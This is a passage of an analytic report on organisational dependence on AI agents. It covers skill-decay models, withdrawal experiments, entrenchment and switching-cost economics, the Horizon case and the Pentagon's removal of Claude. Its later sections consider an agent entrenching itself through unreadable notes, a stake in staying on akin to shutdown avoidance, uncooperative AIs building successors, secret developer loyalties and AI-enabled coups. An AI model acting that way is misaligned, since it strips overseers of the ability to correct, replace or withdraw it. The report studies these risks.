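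Huang and Vishnoi's standard settings are $\theta_a=0.5$, $\kappa=3$ and $\Delta=2$, which put the boundary at one third. (A skill of 0.5 is less feeble than it sounds. An agent that does three quarters of its tasks perfectly and the rest with no skill at all has an effective skill of 0.5, because the model squares errors and so weighs bad ones heavily.)

Two of the wholesaler's buyers might both start with a skill of 0.5, one delegating 30% of her orders and the other 40%. The table shows how they change each month under the two equations, counting a month as half a unit of the model's time. This conversion affects how fast they change but not where they end up.

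| Month | First buyer's skill | Share she delegates | Second buyer's skill | Share she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28% | 0.44 | 46% |
| 12 | 0.58 | 20% | 0.33 | 70% |
| 18 | 0.68 | 9% | 0.15 | 99% |
| 24 | 0.79 | 2% | 0.08 | 100% |

After six months, the two buyers' skills are still close enough for a manager to miss the difference. After that, the second buyer's falling skill makes delegating to the system more attractive, so she practices even less, although each of her choices is reasonable given her skill at the time.

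A better agent makes this more likely. With an agent of skill 0.8, even an equally skilled buyer can delegate only 11% before she crosses the boundary, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary falls at every level of skill as the AI improves. The problem can also take longer to show with a better agent. A person less skilled than the AI gains from delegating at first, but later falls behind where she would have been without it. In one of their examples, this turning point moves from about three months to eight, on the table's scale, as the agent's skill reaches 0.78.

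Huang and Vishnoi's claim that early choices are effectively irreversible holds only while people keep following the second equation when choosing how much to delegate. The firm can tell the second buyer to do all her orders herself. In the model, her skill would then return to 0.5 in about three months if she started in month 12, and in about seven if she started in month 24. She would stay on the good side of the boundary as long as she delegated less than a third of her orders from then on. The model therefore implies that a principal can still withdraw the system, but that withdrawing takes longer the longer the deployment has run.

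The model's main analysis assumes that skill decays to zero, which seems too pessimistic for someone who bought ovens for 20 years. It also makes the strong assumption that a person who practises without the AI always becomes perfect, and so eventually outperforms any imperfect AI. If an agent were better at purchasing than any person could become, the firm would lose its fallback, but its results wouldn't suffer while the agent ran. The model also leaves out checking the AI's work, which might preserve some skill.

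Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted the model to real data either. They illustrate it with a made-up learner who has a skill of 0.45 and delegates 40% of her tasks, far above a boundary of about 11%. Their printed formula for estimating the AI's skill gives 0.04 in this example, but their calculation uses 0.80, so anyone who applied the formula as printed would get the boundary badly wrong.

### Models in which people foresee the loss

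The buyer in Huang and Vishnoi's model looks only at current results, so one might hope that foresight would protect her. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, find that it doesn't always. Their decision-maker knows exactly how AI use erodes skill and chooses the share of AI use, $u$, to maximise output over time, counting later output for less at a discount rate $\delta$. In the simplest case, where the AI helps experts and beginners equally, output is

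$$S+\alpha u-\gamma u^2$$

Here $S$ is the worker's skill, $\alpha$ is the AI's benefit and $\gamma$ makes each further use less valuable. Skill moves at rate $\kappa$ toward $\bar S(1-u)$, where $\bar S$ is the worker's full potential. The best choice is

$$u^*=\frac{1}{2\gamma}\left(\alpha-\frac{\kappa\bar S}{\delta+\kappa}\right)$$

With $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\bar S$ set to 1, $\kappa$ to 0.3 and $\delta$ to 0.1, the decision-maker uses AI for 12.5% of the work. Output rises by 11% at first, then falls to 1.6% below its level without AI. At the decision-maker's discount rate, the early gain outweighs the later loss. A manager with a discount rate of 0.3 would use AI for 25% of the work, and output would end up 6% below its level without AI. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the worker ends up worse off than without AI because the decision-maker is less patient than the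 worker or ignores what skill is worth to the worker elsewhere.

In this simple case, skill has only one long-run level, and it recovers if usage falls. Workers diverge permanently only when the AI's usefulness depends less on the user's expertise. Experts then reach their full potential, while novices lose all skill. This probably applies to an agent that does the whole job.

In *The AI Skill Trap*, Cai (2026) models workers who plan ahead but have careers of limited length. Once their skill falls below a threshold, rebuilding it would take longer than the time they have left to benefit from it. The AI in the model also learns from people's recorded work. Workers who delegate mostly add records that repeat what it has already learned, which makes the data worse for everyone.

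| | Huang and Vishnoi | Caosun and Aral | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people choose AI use | Current results | Discounted future output | Future output over a finite career |
| Effect of full delegation | Skill decays to a floor, usually zero | Skill decays to zero | Learning slows and old knowledge goes out of date |
| Quality of the AI | Fixed | Fixed | Depends on data from people's own work |
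| Why skill stays low | Low skill makes delegation attractive | Early gains outweigh later losses | Rebuilding takes too long |

Cai's results also suggest that preventing skill loss sacrifices much less output than reversing it. If an imagined planner set everyone's AI use, long-run welfare would be 11.8% higher when all new workers start as beginners. The gain shrinks to about 0.3% once Cai counts the output lost while people relearn. A board in month 15 faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since it has to pay for retraining now and has only nine months to benefit.

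All three models assume that delegation reduces practice and that skill needs practice. Testing whether the models hold for real people requires seeing how well people do the work after the AI is taken away.

### Experiments that took the AI away

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Fan reports that students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody had it.

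Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) tested software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster at the task. The effect on quiz scores was large (0.74 standard deviations), but the study had only 52 participants. Larger trials had similar results. Among 1,222 participants in trials by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested revocation messages), AI users later did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without help. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

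These trials mostly measured people who were learning something new, so they apply more to a junior buyer the wholesaler hired in month 6 than to a veteran who already had the skill. There is less evidence on experts. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They compared 1,443 examinations done without the system, some from the three months before its introduction and some from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the exposure was short. But the study was observational, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the drop. Caosun and Aral also cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists' judgement gradually declined as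 they used AI decision support.

Output alone may not reveal a loss of skill. Fan describes records of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their results got worse in supervised tests and better in unsupervised ones. A board that sees only the joint results of its staff and its agent is in a similar position to a teacher who sees only the unsupervised tests.

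### Uses that preserve or build skill

People can use AI without losing their skills. Bastani and colleagues gave another group a version of the same chatbot that offered hints and withheld solutions. These students did 127% better during practice than students without AI, and showed no detectable deficit in the exam. In a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked for explanations, while those who had let the assistant write their text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

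It can work even better to have the person do the task while the AI coaches. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise comforting someone in conversation while an AI evaluated and guided them, and their performance improved by almost one standard deviation. But leaving people to do all the thinking isn't always best. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received only reflection questions revised their work less often than those who received direct suggestions.

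Fan concludes that results consistently depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves, but treats this as a strong candidate explanation that isn't yet settled. The trials that randomised the type of help didn't control how people used it, and in the others people chose how to use it. People who ask for explanations may be good learners who would have done well anyway.

For the wholesaler, this suggests letting buyers choose vendors for some orders themselves and having the agent criticise their choices. That would preserve more of the buyers' skill than having them approve the agent's orders, but it would save less labour.

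### Bans and outages

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT without warning. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study how programmers managed without ChatGPT. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, for four working days before the ban and four after, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain.

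Italian output didn't fall overall. Among users with newer accounts, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users' output showed no clear change, though they resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

This is weak evidence that organisations can withdraw AI without harm. ChatGPT had existed for only four months, so few people could have forgotten how to program. In one test that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect, which may explain why beginners did better without it. GitHub's AI assistant also stayed available, and searches for software to bypass such blocks jumped. *Beyond Code* (2025) also notes that the period was short.

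By 2025 and 2026, programmers had better tools and depended on them more. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, combined a register of AI outages in those years with records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. Traders in this market write programs that look for profitable trades and carry them out without further help. Because the blockchain records both new programs and trades, Wu could observe the development of programs separately from their operation.

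On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders' addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day, 66% two days after the outage and 123% three days after. The drops on the day of the outage and two days later are statistically significant, but the rebound isn't. Over the four days, releases were down about 15%, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 31%. The same traders' releases of other kinds of program showed no clear drop, so a general slowdown is unlikely to be the cause.

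Programs already running mostly continued to operate during outages. Wu found no detectable fall in arbitrage, which exploits price differences between markets. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell, but Wu couldn't establish why. The records don't show which AI service each trader used or whether traders switched to another, and one firm may own many addresses.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an older, more encouraging result from a call centre, where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they had it. They had presumably learned from its suggestions, which they saw in every conversation and could use or reject.

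### A short dip or a lasting loss

Output can fall right after withdrawal for different reasons. Wu's traders may have been able to write their programs by hand but preferred to wait until the service came back. Other people may still have the skill but need a few days to find old passwords and templates, and others may have lost the skill. An outage of a few hours is too short to show which of these is the cause.

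The difference greatly affects the exit cost. Suppose the wholesaler stops the agent in month 15 and its buyers overpay by 5%, or €50,000, in the first month. If they were only out of practice and the overpayment halves every month, it adds up to about €100,000 over the nine months left in the mandate. If it halves only every six months, the total is about €296,000. The first month is the same in both cases, so a firm that tests its fallback for a single day learns how far performance falls but not how long it takes to recover.

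The experiments don't fill this gap, because most tested people only once, within hours or days, and even Barcaui's test after 45 days didn't measure how quickly anyone relearned. People often relearn faster than they first learned, as Hermann Ebbinghaus found in the 1880s when he memorised lists of syllables. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, a veteran whose skill has dropped to 0.08 improves no faster than a beginner at the same level. The model's seven-month recovery for the second buyer may therefore be too long for someone with years of experience, though not for a new hire.

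Outages also reveal little about whether an organisation has lost the staff and procedures it needs to work without the system. An organisation doesn't hire a buyer or rewrite a contract because a service is down for eight hours. A planned and lasting removal, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude, is a better test, as is a fallback drill that lasts until stock has to be reordered.

### From chat assistants to agents

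Nearly all the trials tested assistants that answer questions while a person works on the task. With an agent on a 24-month mandate, the buyers don't see most of the orders at all. In the models this puts $p$ or $u$ close to 1, where skill falls fastest. The trials are consistent with this, since the people who delegated most usually lost the most skill or gained the least. But they chose to delegate, and did so for hours or weeks, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be after two years.

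The two buyers who became the operator might keep more of their skill than the three who moved to other jobs. They still set spending limits and answer the agent's questions, which takes some knowledge of the market. But Caosun and Aral summarise research on automation in aviation and medical monitoring, which found that people who supervise a system often miss problems it doesn't flag, and that neither experience nor training reliably prevents this. Supervising the agent also gives the two buyers little practice in choosing vendors.

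A chatbot user also knows where her work stands when the service fails, because she has the half-written program in front of her and remembers what it was for. The wholesaler's buyers may not know which deliveries are late, what the agent promised to which vendor, or why it stopped buying from another. They would lack this information even if they had kept all their skill, and none of the trials measures the effect of lacking it. Good handover notes would help if the buyers can read and trust them.

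On the other hand, an agent can reduce the firm's dependence if it leaves behind tools that work without it, as the programs of Wu's traders did. An ordinary program that the buyers can read and change could do much of the purchasing agent's work, such as reordering frying pans when the stock falls below a set level. If it handled half of the 40 daily orders, a firm that can manage seven by hand could cover 27 on the day it stopped the agent.

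## Operators and suppliers with a stake in continuation

Someone at the wholesaler would have to commission the simple reordering program that would help the firm manage without its agent. The two former buyers who now operate the agent are the obvious candidates, but they may never suggest it because their present jobs depend on the agent. The supplier has even less reason to suggest it. Both can make the agent harder to withdraw without lying or breaking a rule, through everyday choices about what to build, write down and report.

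### Investments that make a manager hard to replace

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) analyses this problem for company managers. A manager can spend shareholders' money on projects that are worth more under him than under anyone else. Replacing him then costs the shareholders more, so he can demand higher pay or more freedom. The same reasoning applies to anyone who values a job. A secretary, for example, has an incentive to keep files in a way that others can't easily follow.

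In the model, the manager invests an amount $I$, at a price $p$ per unit, in something he runs better than any replacement would. Before his pay, the firm is worth

$$V_m = a_m B(I) - pI \qquad\text{or}\qquad V_r = a_r B(I) - pI$$

depending on whether he stays or a replacement takes over. Here $a_m$ and $a_r$ are the two people's abilities, and $B(I)$ is the return per unit of ability, which grows more slowly as $I$ rises. The investment is irreversible, so the replacement can't sell it. The manager negotiates his pay afterwards. In a simple version, he receives a fraction $f$ of the difference $V_m - V_r$, and he also owns a share $\beta$ of the firm.

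The firm is worth most when $a_m B'(I) = p$, that is, when the last euro invested returns exactly one euro. The manager prefers the investment at which

$$\beta\,[a_m B'(I) - p] + (1-\beta)\,f\,(a_m - a_r)\,B'(I) = 0$$

The second term is positive because investing more widens the gap between him and his replacement, which raises his pay. The first term must then be negative, which means he invests too much.

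Suppose the head of the wholesaler's operating unit decides how much to spend on custom tools for the agent, such as approval rules and dashboards that only her unit knows how to maintain. In units of €100,000, tools that cost $I$ return $2\sqrt I$ with her in charge and $1.6\sqrt I$ with the best replacement in charge. She receives a quarter of the difference as extra pay, and a share of the firm's profit.

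| Her share of profit | What she spends | Return minus cost | Cost of replacing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (she owns the firm) | €100,000 | €100,000 | €40,000 |
| 20% | €144,000 | €96,000 | €48,000 |
| 10% | €210,000 | €80,000 | €58,000 |
| 5% | €380,000 | €10,000 | €78,000 |

With a 10% share, she gains only about €2,000 by spending €210,000 instead of €100,000, while the tools' net return falls by €20,000. Shleifer and Vishny warn that pursuing fairly small private gains can cause large losses in this way. With a 1% share, she would want to spend about €3.5 million, so in practice a budget would have to limit her spending.

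The manager becomes more expensive to replace even if the board rightly treats the cost of the tools as sunk. But this happens only if the board lets the spending go ahead before it understands the consequences. Shleifer and Vishny think it may be easy for a board to see that an investment has made the firm more dependent on a manager, even when it can't tell whether the investment was a good one.

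In the model, owning more of the firm always makes a manager more careful. But in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) found that among 371 large American firms in 1980, market value relative to assets first rose with the board's ownership share, then fell, then rose slightly. Shleifer and Vishny also concede that it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers choose such projects because they enjoy them.

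### What the operator builds and reports

Both an AI agent and the people who run it can become hard to replace. A clear manual makes the agent more useful but lets anyone run it. Leaving exceptions unwritten, such as which vendor may deliver late and whose invoices need a second look, makes both the agent and its operator harder to replace. An operator who wants to stay therefore has reason to improve the agent and neglect the manual.

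Informal promises have a similar effect. Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers make too many of a firm's agreements informal, because the firm keeps a written contract when a manager leaves but may lose a promise that rested on his reputation. If the operator has assured a vendor by telephone that the agent will overlook small delays, the firm may lose the vendor's goodwill when the operator leaves.

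The operator also supplies the figures the board uses to decide whether to withdraw the agent. In month 9, with 15 months to go, an expected overpayment of €20,000 a month adds up to an expected loss of €300,000 from keeping the agent. If the exit cost is €150,000, the board should withdraw it. But if the operator estimates the loss a third too low and the exit cost half as high again, the board compares a loss of €200,000 with an exit cost of €225,000 and keeps the agent. The operator could believe both figures. The exit cost is partly a guess because nobody at the firm has withdrawn such an agent before, and people who run a system every day mostly see it working, so they may underestimate the loss.

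Some operators would welcome a withdrawal. If the two former buyers could return to buying at the same pay and preferred that work, they might exaggerate the agent's faults. But they have a stake in keeping the agent if running it has brought them higher salaries or their own department.

### Switching costs and the supplier

The supplier earns money for as long as the wholesaler keeps paying, and dissatisfied customers often keep paying because moving is costly. The wholesaler faces switching costs in the sense used in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), because it has made several investments specific to its current supplier that it would have to repeat for a new one.

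| What the wholesaler has | Why a new supplier means doing it again | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Staff adjusted them for months to suit one model's habits | €10,000 |
| Logs and notes | Another model may misread them | €10,000 |
| Integrations | The bank, stock system and vendors connect to the supplier's software | €20,000 |
| Approvals | The bank, insurer and auditor approved this particular agent | €10,000 |

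Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional ones. If the wholesaler tried another supplier and returned six months later, its old prompts would probably still work, because it had already learned how to write them. But the bank might insist on approving the first agent again. All of these costs count toward the exit cost when the fallback is another company's agent. If human buyers take over, the wholesaler no longer needs the prompts but may need the notes even more.

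Switching costs also affect prices. In the simplest model, two identical suppliers compete for a customer over two periods and can't commit to future prices. Serving the customer costs them $c_1$ in the first period and $c_2$ in the second, and switching costs the customer $s$. In the second period, the incumbent can charge just under $c_2+s$, since the rival won't go below $c_2$ and the customer would have to pay $s$ to switch. Both suppliers want that second-period profit of about $s$, so they bid the first-period price down to about $c_1-s$.

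If running the agent costs €80,000 a year and switching costs €50,000, the wholesaler pays €30,000 in the first year and €130,000 in the second. The two-year total of €160,000 is the same as it would be without switching costs. A cheap first year is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will cost, but an expensive second year doesn't by itself prove that the customer got a bad deal.

The two prices no longer balance if the switching cost grows unexpectedly. Suppose everyone expected it to be €50,000, but it reached €90,000 by the second year. The supplier can then charge €170,000 that year, and the two prices total €200,000. Had the suppliers expected this, competition would have forced them to give the wholesaler the extra €40,000 in the first year. A supplier that has already won a customer therefore has reason to increase that customer's dependence, for instance by lending it an engineer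 who connects every new vendor to the supplier's own software.

Farrell and Klemperer think the simplest model is too favourable. In their view, switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them, and companies probably make their products incompatible too often. They also cite a 1993 study by Greenstein of US federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. The agencies tended to return to a vendor they already used, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons why that vendor might suit them.

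The customer's managers also remain responsible for decisions based on a model whose limits the supplier set in training. Park calls this "stacked delegation". When he had models rank stakeholders, alignment training changed which groups they favoured instead of making them neutral. He did not test whether a model favours its own supplier's interests, but the wholesaler couldn't rule out such a bias by reading its own prompts.

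### What would have to be true of the agent

An AI agent would behave like Shleifer and Vishny's manager only if it had a reason to stay on, of the same kind that could lead an agent to avoid shutdown. It would also need to be able to turn the firm's resources into things only it can use, and to foresee that the board would keep it for that reason. Finally, it would have to care more about staying on than about an instruction to keep its work easy to hand over. It wouldn't need a salary, because the manager's reward in the model can also be more freedom, and the agent's could be fewer checks.

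The purchasing agent could already make itself hard to replace by keeping its notes in a private shorthand. After 15 months, they would be as useless to a successor as the secretary's files. The shorthand wouldn't prove a motive, because an agent that can take in only a limited amount of text has an innocent reason to write briefly. A better test is whether the notes become harder to read when the agent expects to be replaced, since an agent that was just being brief would have no reason to change them then. The shutdown experiments described earlier tested models facing imminent shutdown, so they don't show whether any model would prepare for one months in advance.

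Entrenchment could also spread without any agent aiming at it. Suppose 50 firms have agents that write readable notes and another 50 have agents that write in shorthand. Each year, firms drop 40% of the agents that write readable notes but only 10% of those that write in shorthand, because the shorthand agents are harder to leave. After two years, 18 of the first group and about 40 of the second remain, so the share that writes in shorthand has risen from 50% to 69%. If developers then trained new models on the records of surviving deployments, the new models might also learn to write in shorthand.

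EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has modelled a related process in which AIs help build their successors. Some of this work is uncooperative, meaning that it produces successors that are harder to correct and that pass the tendency on. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative successors by accident. On the model's central assumptions, the uncooperative share of the work settles at about 25%, and halving the accident rate would bring it just under 10%. However, these figures assume that all misbehaviour spreads to successors. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true today, and that the uncooperative share stays small if only a fraction of misbehaviour spreads. A purchasing agent differs from the AIs in the model because it doesn't build its successor, though its successor will read its notes.

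### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, is a long-running case of an operator defending an automated system and then struggling to replace it. Horizon is conventional software, not AI, and records transactions in post office branches. Patterson, writing on behalf of the supplier, explains in *Fourth Corporate Witness Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* that the first version copied data between branch counters and central servers.

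In the first volume of its final report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout began in 1999 that Horizon could show false losses in a branch's accounts. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as the first version of Horizon was in use, until 2010.

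Postmasters, who ran the branches, began to complain almost as soon as they had Horizon. The Post Office held them liable for the apparent losses, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted many of them in England and Wales based on Horizon's data. According to the inquiry, many hundreds of people across the United Kingdom were wrongly convicted, and many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses.

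A postmaster who suspected a software error had to argue with the Post Office, which ran the software and treated the disputed figures as proof. The Post Office's stake in those figures probably grew with every case, because admitting an error after ten years would have cast doubt on ten years of convictions. Shleifer and Vishny's model doesn't include this kind of stake, which came from statements the operator would later have to retract and required no investment. This is an inference about motives, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has yet to publish its remaining volumes.

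In 2019 about 555 claimants won their High Court case against the Post Office, and the court accepted their main contentions about the Horizon system. The Post Office then knew it had to replace the system, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*, but six years later branches were still using Horizon and it was still producing discrepancies.

Christopher Brocklesby led the Post Office's project to replace Horizon until September 2024. The following month he told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that Fujitsu still ran most of the service and that the new system had reached about five branches. Nobody on the Post Office board had IT experience. He thought the directors could still follow the trend in defects, but he found it hard to discuss the replacement with them in detail.

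The inquiry also showed minutes from July 2024 to Brocklesby. At the time, Post Office executives were considering whether to resume recovering losses from postmasters who didn't agree to pay. They first wanted confirmation that Horizon's data was reliable, and were waiting for it from the Post Office's IT department and Fujitsu. Those two may have known the system best, but the IT department operated it and Fujitsu sold it.

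Replacement has also gone badly for more ordinary reasons. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office abandoned an earlier plan to divide Fujitsu's work among several suppliers, and paid IBM millions of pounds for work already done. A former chairman and a chief financial officer told the inquiry that the current project lacked governance, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*. Computer Weekly also reports that Fujitsu won a one-year extension worth £40 million in December 2024. *'Sums this country up'* (Sledge, 2025) reports that a further contract, worth £41 million, keeps Horizon in use until March 2027, more than seven years after the judgment. Exit costs and poor project management were enough to keep the system in place even after the Post Office had lost in court over its reliability.

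### When the operator is a ruler

A board can dismiss an operator because other people carry out its decision. The bank changes the mandate, and IT staff cancel the logins. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers what could happen in a state if AI systems replaced the people who carry out its leaders' decisions. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that obeyed only the ruler would remove this check.

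Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, each of whom has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten obey is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If loyal AI systems replace eight of them, the probability rises to 64%. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions aren't independent, but replacing them with loyal AI systems would still plausibly make full obedience more likely.

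Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways AI could make coups easier. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to them. A developer could give its AI systems a secret loyalty that lasts through later generations and eventually reaches the military. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, design weapons or break into computers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

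The argument assumes AI far more capable than today's, better than the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and able to control robots that replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will exist. It also expects strong pressure to make government AI systems follow the law, so it worries that leaders might overcome this pressure, not that AI would obey them blindly by default.

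Until robots can do almost all physical work, a ruler will still need people to maintain power stations and repair machines, and those workers could strike. The ruler would also worry that the builders had secretly kept the army's obedience for themselves. Both problems make a takeover by one person harder, but they offer less protection against a small group that includes the builders.

An agent that does whatever its controller says is easy for a legitimate government to correct, but it is just as useful to someone who has seized control of it. Forethought therefore wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups. This need not make them harder to shut down, since an agent can refuse an order and still accept shutdown.

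### What limits entrenchment

Competition among suppliers helps most when their models are interchangeable. If common formats for logs and connections cut the wholesaler's switching cost from €50,000 to €10,000, its supplier can charge at most €90,000 in the second year instead of €130,000. In the simplest economic model, the first year then costs €40,000 more, so the wholesaler mainly gains the freedom to leave. Farrell and Klemperer favour public policies that promote compatibility. A customer can also make switching easier itself. The Post Office began to take over the parts of Horizon that connect it to banks and the Royal Mail, partly to make the eventual move easier.

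Being able to swap one model for another doesn't weaken an operator who keeps the list of exceptions in her head without writing it down. Competition among suppliers might also help a ruler get rid of one that refuses to help, since governments can drop suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

Audits can reduce the operator's control over information if the auditor doesn't rely on the operator or supplier for answers. A board could start by auditing dependence, which may be easier to see than value. For example, it could ask someone from outside the unit to run the agent for a week with only the written manual. Secret loyalties are much harder to audit for. Forethought recommends such audits but warns that detection could be very difficult, especially if the developer is technically far ahead of its overseers.

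A board can also change what the operator stands to gain. Shleifer and Vishny discuss strict budgets, careful choice of managers, and job protection or generous severance pay. In the example with a 10% profit share, capping spending on custom tools at €120,000 would bring the firm within €1,000 of the best result, although a cap can also block good projects. Alternatively, the firm could pay the head of the unit a fixed sum, regardless of how hard she was to replace. A payment of about €12,000 would leave her as well off as before and the other owners about €20,000 better off.

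A new operator who didn't sign the earlier reports can admit that they were wrong. But she inherits the custom tools and has to learn the work from her predecessor's notes, so replacing the operator helps more before the deployment becomes hard to withdraw. Elections can likewise bring in leaders who aren't tied to earlier decisions, as long as enough people are still willing and able to carry out the result. Forethought therefore recommends that governments set limits in advance, by buying military AI from several providers and letting no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power.

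## Withdrawals of deployed AI systems and what they took

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's Claude models from its systems, although many users wanted to keep them. Officials publicly set a deadline, and court records and press reports cover much of what followed. The removal took about seven months, whereas some civilian agencies cut off the same models within hours. Developers have stopped their own models just as quickly.

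### What the Pentagon had to remove

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, later said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

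Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, describes this use as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she says Claude sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. A Reuters report in Air Force Times says developers had also built agents to sift through large amounts of data, and staff had used Claude to automate series of tasks.

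The most important of those places was the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir. Analysts use it to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's copy of a BBC report, Claude and other language models then worked on this data, for instance to identify possible targets. The platform also contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

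A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. It was harder to disconnect each integration separately and to get any replacement through the security review required for classified systems. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

### The order and its deadline

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to do so. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from certain contracts.

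Reports date the designation anywhere from February to 5 March, because Hegseth announced it, signed it and sent it on different days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives his letter |
| 5 March | The Pentagon announces that it has notified Anthropic, and its chief information officer gives units 180 days to remove the products |
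| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks one of two designations |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other |
| 27 August | The California judge strikes down the first designation |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The California court, which had the government's own file, dates the chief information officer's memo to 5 March, while Mint gives 6 March. The six-month deadline from the announcement fell on 27 August, and the 180-day deadline from the memo fell on 1 September. The Pentagon's statement came 220 days after the announcement, which was 39 days after the first deadline and 34 days after the second. MeriTalk, which received the same statement, says it came eight months after the designation, but the gap was just over seven months.

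### A fast stop at civilian agencies

The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service on 27 February. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week.

At least one department stopped using Claude before checking what depended on it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it instructed its staff to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

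These agencies could stop quickly because they only had to block access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records when they did so, but not how their work went afterwards. Some of them may have used Claude very little. Not every stop lasted. NASA ended at least some of its access around the end of February, but according to news reports the court cites, it was deploying Anthropic's Mythos by about mid-April.

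### Exemptions and delays at the Pentagon

According to Mint, the Pentagon's memo directed officials to prioritise removing Anthropic's products from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the end of the 180 days.

Units could ask to keep Claude for longer if they needed it for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists" and submitted a plan for limiting the risks. This is a sensible rule for avoiding sudden failures, but it favors units that had let their alternatives disappear over those that had kept a second system ready, which would have to leave on schedule. Unless the exemption ends on a fixed date, an exempt unit has little reason to build a fallback.

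Many users also delayed without an exemption. In March, people at the Pentagon told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay too, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to move fully to another supplier or to leave in a way that would let them return quickly.

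Waiting can be reasonable for a single office. If moving costs $1 million and there is an even chance that the order will be dropped, an office that waits saves $500,000 on average, provided it can still move in time. But if many offices wait, they will all need the same programmers and security reviewers just before the deadline.

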